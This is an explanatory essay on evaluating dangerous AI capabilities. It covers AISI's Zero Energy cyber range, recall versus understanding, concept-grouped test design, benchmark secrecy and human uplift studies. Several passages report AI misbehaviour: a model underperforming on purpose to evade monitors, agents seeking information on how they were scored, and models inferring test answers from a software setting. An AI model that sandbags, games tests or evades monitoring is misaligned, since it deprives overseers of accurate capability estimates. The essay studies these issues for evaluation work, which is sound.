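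With help from the security company SpecterOps, AISI then built Zero Energy, a harder network that represents a company doing sensitive research. The network has stronger protection and no planted route for an attacker, so its builders did not know whether an attack could succeed. The models were told only to gain control of the research part of the network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

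GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs and GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12, Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

Several conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. The network had automatic protection software but no security team watching it, and one standard Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A router fault let the models reach internal systems without breaking in from outside, although they had no passwords. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who cautioned that the result does not prove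 AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

### How far recall could explain the Zero Energy result

The models could not have memorised a solution to Zero Energy, because the network was new and nobody had written one. They also had no internet access during the test. AISI had not planned the router fault that made the task easier, so no training text could have described that either.

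They must still have recalled a great deal, because the network ran on ordinary commercial software and the public literature on attacking such software is large. Zero Energy held out a particular combination of familiar parts, but not the parts themselves or the general idea of attacking a company network.

The models may also have known about specific flaws. The systems dated from before September 2026 and lacked the latest security updates, so a model trained late enough could have read about the flaws those updates fixed. This is more plausible for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, than for GPT-6 Astra, which was already available in September and also succeeded in every completed run.

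GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are further evidence that recall was not enough, because it came out only a few months earlier and had probably trained on much of the same literature. The successful runs also support this. AISI reports that the two Astra models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, and that it had not seen this behaviour on any of its earlier networks.

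The newer models might also have practised on many simulated networks during training. Even without recalling a solution, they could then be better at this kind of exercise than at attacking a real company, much as practice on generated puzzles can raise ARC scores.

The 23 successes also all come from one network, Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 attempts, which gives a 95% range of 76–100% for its success rate on that network under the same conditions. The range doesn't apply to other networks, because none were tested. AISI plans a new version with better isolation and two starting positions, one inside the network and one outside. The outside start will show whether the models can also break in, but finding out how widely their skill extends will take networks with different software and defences.

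A remembered method is as useful to an attacker as a new one, so recall doesn't make the result harmless. But whether the models relied on recall affects how a defender should respond. If they had depended on published flaws, installing security updates promptly would stop most of their attacks. Since they seem to have worked out at least part of the route themselves, a company would also need people or systems that notice an intruder within the hours an attack takes. Zero Energy had no security team, so that defence wasn't tested.

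## Whether dangerous-capability tests can be organised by concept

The main objection to building dangerous-capability tests around concepts is that a memorised dangerous answer is still dangerous. If a model can recite a working method for making a toxin, a criminal can use it whether or not the model understands it. A company that discounted a high score as recall could release a dangerous model.

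The objection is right about what a model can do now. Chan and colleagues describe an analysis that found leading models could accurately guide a user through recovering a live human virus from commercially made DNA. The risk would be the same if the models did this by recalling published papers.

But companies also need to know how a model would handle problems nobody has written about, or how much ability it would keep if they removed a subject from its training data. A model that relies on recall should do badly when a procedure fails in an undocumented way, and should lose most of its ability when the relevant documents are removed. A model that understands the subject might work out the missing method from related material. The biology thresholds in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reflect this difference. A model reaches "High" if it could meaningfully help novices create known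 threats, which it might do by recall alone. It can reach "Critical" by being able to help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous threat.

A concept-organised test would mainly help with predictions about new problems. The case for such a test rests on four premises:

1. A dangerous ability breaks down into concepts.
2. Harmless items can exercise the same concepts.
3. Testers can keep the items unlike any public text.
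4. A score across the group predicts how the model would do on dangerous cases that nobody tests.

### Dividing an ability into concepts

Computer security is the easiest field to divide by concept. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes a private set of hacking problems built from 12 templates: five easy, five medium and two hard. Each template covers a different technique for taking control of a program or getting round its defences. Testers can turn a template into many problems by changing the target program's memory layout.

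This is close to a set of concept groups, although problems from one template are too alike to count as independent evidence. Meta tested four open models, all now well behind the leading models, and reported only how many of 12 problems each one solved. Each solved one or two, all of them easy. These results can't show whether a model understood a technique or only solved one example of it.

Biology is harder to divide into concepts. The experts who worked with Meta started from the stages of an attack, such as obtaining an organism, growing it and storing it. Each stage draws on many concepts, which somebody would still have to identify.

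Even with a good list of concepts, testing each one separately doesn't measure whether a model can combine them. In another of Meta's tests, models tried to break into ten practice machines. When a model failed a step, it received the result of that step so that it could attempt the next. In their best attempts, the models completed 41–54% of the steps on average, but none fully broke into any machine. Testers would therefore need whole tasks as well as tests grouped by concept.

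### Harmless stand-ins

Developers already use harmless substitutes for dangerous material. For one of Meta's tests, experts chose 15 low-risk organisms with properties similar to those of dangerous ones. They wrote 60 detailed procedures for obtaining and growing the low-risk organisms, including variants for different methods and conditions, and these yielded 400 multiple-choice questions.

OpenAI's newest stand-in tests are further from the real danger. In one, the model predicts how mutations change the function of a well-studied human protein. In another, it predicts how viruses that infect only bacteria will evolve. OpenAI acknowledges that neither task is itself a biological threat.

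A stand-in that more closely resembles the dangerous case gives better evidence about it, but is also more likely to help someone do harm. Testing concepts eases this conflict, because the reason for including a control is the same whether the tube contains egg white or a toxin. However, no harmless item can test whether a model knows a specific fact about a dangerous organism. The second premise therefore holds for general reasoning but not for specialised facts, so testers would still need knowledge tests such as WMDP.

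### A worked design: why did the measurement fail?

To measure how much protein is in a sample, a researcher can add a dye that turns bluer the more protein there is, then measure the colour with a machine. Each test item describes how somebody carried out this measurement and what readings they got. The solver has to say what probably went wrong and which further check would confirm it.

The test has three concept groups:

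- **Missing control.** A control is a comparison sample whose result the researcher can predict. In this item, every tube seems to contain protein, but nobody measured a tube with only the dye and the liquid used to dissolve the samples. That liquid may turn the dye blue by itself.
- **Dilution error.** A researcher dilutes a sample tenfold three times and expects readings of 1,000, 100, 10 and 1. The actual readings are 1,000, 100, 1 and 0.1. Everything from the third tube on is ten times too low, so the mistake probably happened when the researcher filled that tube.
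- **Mixed-up samples.** Two samples each give the result expected of the other, and repeat readings of each tube agree. Swapped labels explain this better than careless measurement.

Each group has three levels of difficulty. In an easy item, a single reading identifies the fault. In a medium item, the solver has to compare several readings. In a hard item, two different faults fit the readings, and the solver has to choose a measurement that tells them apart.

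The items also come from three sources. Published items come from textbooks and troubleshooting guides. Altered items keep the published fault but change the sample, the numbers and the step where the fault occurs. After the model's training has ended, scientists supply new items by describing unpublished mishaps from their own work. The test has ten items for each combination of concept, difficulty and source, or 270 in total.

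The scores in this table are invented. Each score combines the three concepts, so it covers 30 items. Each model gets 166 of the 270 items right (61%).

| Invented scores | Model A, published | Model A, altered | Model A, new | Model B, published | Model B, altered | Model B, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 93% | 70% | 60% | 80% | 77% | 77% |
| Medium | 93% | 53% | 40% | 63% | 63% | 60% |
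| Hard | 90% | 33% | 20% | 43% | 43% | 47% |
| All levels | 92% | 52% | 40% | 62% | 61% | 61% |

Model A seems to recall its answers. It does almost as well on hard published items as on easy ones, because a stored answer is no harder to retrieve when the problem is hard. Its score drops as soon as the items change. Model B does worse as the items get harder, but their source makes almost no difference to its score, as we would expect if it works the answers out.

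Model A would be more useful to someone following a published procedure who runs into a documented fault, and Model B would be more useful if the fault were new. If developers removed the published guides from the training data, Model A would probably lose more of its ability.

Model A's 52-point gap between published and new items is far too large to be due to chance, since its standard error is about six points if the items are independent. Model B's one-point gap is less conclusive, because a true gap of nearly 15 points could produce it by chance. Both interpretations assume that the three sources are equally hard, which testers would have to check by giving the items to people.

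Two of OpenAI's existing tests show why. ProtocolQA Open-Ended has 108 questions about errors inserted into published laboratory procedures. TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions about procedures that are not available online. The table includes GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a biology model whose scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026).

| Solver | Published procedures | Unpublished procedures |
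|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 41% | 48% |
| GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | 36% | 53% |
| Expert at the 80th percentile | 54% | 36% |

Experts found the unpublished set harder, yet both models did better on it. If the models had relied on having read the procedures, we would expect them to do worse on the unpublished set. But the published procedures contain glaring errors while the unpublished ones contain subtle errors, and different experts took each test. Astra also refused some questions. The comparison is evidence against simple recall of procedures, but it can't replace a test with matched items.

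### Finding new items and keeping them secret

TroubleshootingBench is a good model for writing items unlike public text. Scientists with a PhD wrote out procedures they had personally used in the laboratory. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to change several steps significantly. They wrote three questions about each of 52 procedures, and other experts reviewed them. At that rate, the 90 new items in the worked design would need 30 procedures.

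Experts are expensive, however. To get human scores on three tasks, Liu and colleagues paid biologists $200 per task for a total of 175 hours of work, and got nine to 13 results per task. They also note that there is no agreement on who counts as an expert. Even fewer people can write items on hazardous subjects, because few have done the work and some of them may not be free to describe it. Harmless items would help, since anyone with laboratory experience could write about a failed protein measurement.

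New material for computer security tests appears all the time. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 78.5% to 5.5% on the version of ExploitBench rebuilt from recent flaws, an even larger drop than GPT-6 Astra's. Greater difficulty could again explain some of the drop.

Secret test questions become less useful the more they are used. When an outside tester runs them on a company's model, they usually pass through the company's servers, as the semi-private ARC tasks do, and could be copied there. Even if nobody copies them, developers who compare many versions of a model on the same questions may choose training methods that happen to suit those questions. A test also stops being informative when models do too well on it, and OpenAI is considering retiring TroubleshootingBench for this reason.

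Tests can also contain clues to their own answers. In one of OpenAI's protein tests, exactly one of five candidates was right, but the model was not supposed to have this information. Although the data were private and had never leaked, some unfinished versions of the model inferred it from a setting in the test software that had "single_true" in its name. OpenAI is retiring this test.

Secrecy also keeps outsiders from checking whether the items are sound. Meta sorts its biology tests into public tests, private tests of dual-use knowledge, and private tests of high-risk work. Independent researchers can repeat only the public ones. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for what companies should report about such tests, including how they ran them and how the results affected their decisions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark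 evaluations?* (2025) compares reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with that standard.

Another partial remedy is to give trusted outsiders access to both the items and the model. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes how SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave the model knowledge tests and multi-step tasks before its release and had its scientists question a version without safeguards. The public still has to trust SecureBio, but no longer has to rely only on the developer's account.

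A concept-organised test on a harmless subject could be more open than a dangerous-capability test. Its makers could publish one of its three groups in full, such as the dilution errors, and keep the other two private. The published group would soon be useless for testing, but critics could use it to judge how well the makers write items.

### Whether the score predicts anything dangerous

The fourth premise is the weakest. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety tests fail, separates several kinds of evidence that a test is valid, including whether it covers the subject and whether its scores fit those of related tests and predict later behaviour. *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) instead stresses whether a test distinguishes the claimed ability from other ways of getting a high score. Matched published and new items are designed to make that distinction, but even if they made it perfectly,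 they might not predict how a model would handle a dangerous project.

Testing directly whether results on a safe task predict results on a dangerous one would mean letting people attempt the dangerous task. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) suggest an indirect method in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*. Experts would rate tasks on features such as the expertise, time and materials they need, and compute how similar any two tasks are. Researchers would then measure how well results on one safe task predict results on another, and how quickly the prediction weakens as the tasks become less alike. From this they could estimate whether a safe task is similar enough to a dangerous one to predict results on it.

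Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate their method by comparing designing a procedure for making a harmless protein with planning how to acquire hazardous biological materials. Using made-up numbers that aren't realistic, they give the two tasks a similarity of 0.78 and the safe task an 88% chance of being a valid substitute. With the same settings, a task with a similarity of zero would still have a 68% chance of being valid. They also count a substitute as valid if its results have a correlation of at least 0.25 with those of the dangerous task. At that level, the safe task would account for only about 6% of the variation in results on the dangerous one. A company deciding whether to release a model would need a much closer link.

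The prediction is less certain because lab work also takes hands-on skill. A model could diagnose every failed measurement in the test and still be little help to someone who can't handle a pipette. Experts disagree about how much this matters. According to the analysis that Chan and colleagues describe, others have overstated this barrier. Robots may also lower it. Chan and colleagues report that BioMARS, a system that combines AI models with a two-armed robot, carried out cell-culture work about as well as people did by hand.

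Written and simulated tests can also underestimate a model. In the robot experiments by Liu and colleagues, o4-mini-high did better in the real laboratory than in simulation. They suspect that the model did not always check its programs in the simulator, whereas in the laboratory it had to correct them until they ran.

### Refusing, holding back and noticing the test

A model's score can also understate its ability if it refuses to answer. GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on a private set of 60 multiple-choice questions about creating biological threats. OpenAI also reports a score of 90%, which counts refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct, a difference of 16 questions. If Astra had answered those 16 as accurately as the other 44, of which it got 38 right, it would have scored about 86%, above OpenAI's 80% threshold. Another advantage of harmless items, such as a question about a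 failed protein measurement, is that models should be less likely to refuse them.

Deliberate underperformance is harder to detect. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could do badly on purpose without being caught. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test also looked for information on how they were being scored, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

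Graded concept groups give some protection against a model that fails on purpose. If it fails items at random, it will get some easy ones wrong and some hard ones right, and testers can notice the odd pattern. To avoid this, the model would have to fail mostly on the hard items, consistently across all three groups. A capable model that can judge difficulty might manage that, so testers would catch only crude attempts this way.

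### What researchers have tried so far

No one has yet published a dangerous-capability test that groups items by concept, grades them by difficulty, and matches published items with altered and new ones. Existing tests have some of these features. *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026), for example, is designed to measure more than recall, but it groups its biological design tasks by risk, in eight categories, rather than by the concepts needed to solve them.

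In the closest trial, *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) at Imperial College London and AISI made 24 versions of each of 16 hacking puzzles, including the original. Their software changed the code without changing what it did, so the same solution worked for every version of a puzzle. They ran 13 model set-ups five times on every version. The table gives average success rates for some of the changes.

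| Change to the puzzle's code | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Useless functions added | 94% |
| Useless loops added | 89% |
| Loops, conditions, functions and comments all added | 64% |
| All of these added and the original names changed | 56% |
| Code scrambled by a separate program | 28% |

Renaming alone had little effect, so the models weren't relying on familiar names in the code. The heavier changes are harder to interpret because they also make the code harder to read for a solver that has never seen the puzzle. The original puzzles were also mostly easy, because Honarvar and colleagues chose ones that models could already solve. Only two of the 18 otherwise suitable problems in Cybench qualified.

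Each family contains altered versions of a single problem, so it is not a concept group. To build a concept group, testers would combine several families that require the same idea. The collection already has material for a small one, because in five of the 16 puzzles the solver can find a password in the code that checks it. A tester could write new puzzles based on the same idea, then compare the models' success on the old and new ones.

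### Realistic exercises and trials with people

The main alternative is to test something closer to the harm. In an exercise such as AISI's Zero Energy, a model must find its own route through a whole network, so the result reflects how well it combines skills, which concept groups leave out. Meta's report lists realistic networks, security controls and defenders who respond among the things its own hacking puzzles lack. A successful attack on a realistic network is better evidence of what safeguards a model needs today than any set of concept scores.

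Where the danger comes from a person using a model, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend human uplift studies, which measure how much a model adds to what people can already do. They want at least three conditions: people with ordinary tools such as web search, the model alone, and people with the model. Their main measure is the ratio

$$U=\frac{\text{performance of people with the model}}{\text{performance of people without it}}.$$

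A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference. If people can do the task only with the model, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the model needs the closest scrutiny.

They list nine public evaluations of this kind, which used models that newer ones have since surpassed. Five report ratios, ranging from 0.94 for teams planning a biological attack to 2.5 for people using Claude Opus 4 to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Data is available for only one of the nine, and some had ten or fewer people in each condition.

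A trial with only ten people in each group can easily miss a real danger. If 20% of people succeed at a task without a model and 50% succeed with it, a trial of that size would usually fail to find a statistically significant difference. Researchers would need about 60 people in each group to detect the difference 95% of the time.

Uplift studies also depend on harmless substitute tasks, because asking volunteers to make a weapon would be unethical. Researchers must therefore still predict performance on dangerous tasks from performance on safe ones, though these studies do capture how people actually use a model. The studies can also take months, and developers may release newer models in that time. Vaccaro and colleagues propose estimating each new model's uplift from cheap benchmark scores and repeating the human trial only when the estimate is worrying.

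Concept scores could be among those benchmarks. A team could give the protein-measurement test to every model used in a series of laboratory trials, then check whether scores on the published items or the new ones better predicted how much each model helped people. If scores on the new items were the better predictor, that would be direct evidence that understanding matters for real assistance. The five evaluations with ratios are too few and too different to settle this, so the trials would have to use the same tasks with many models.
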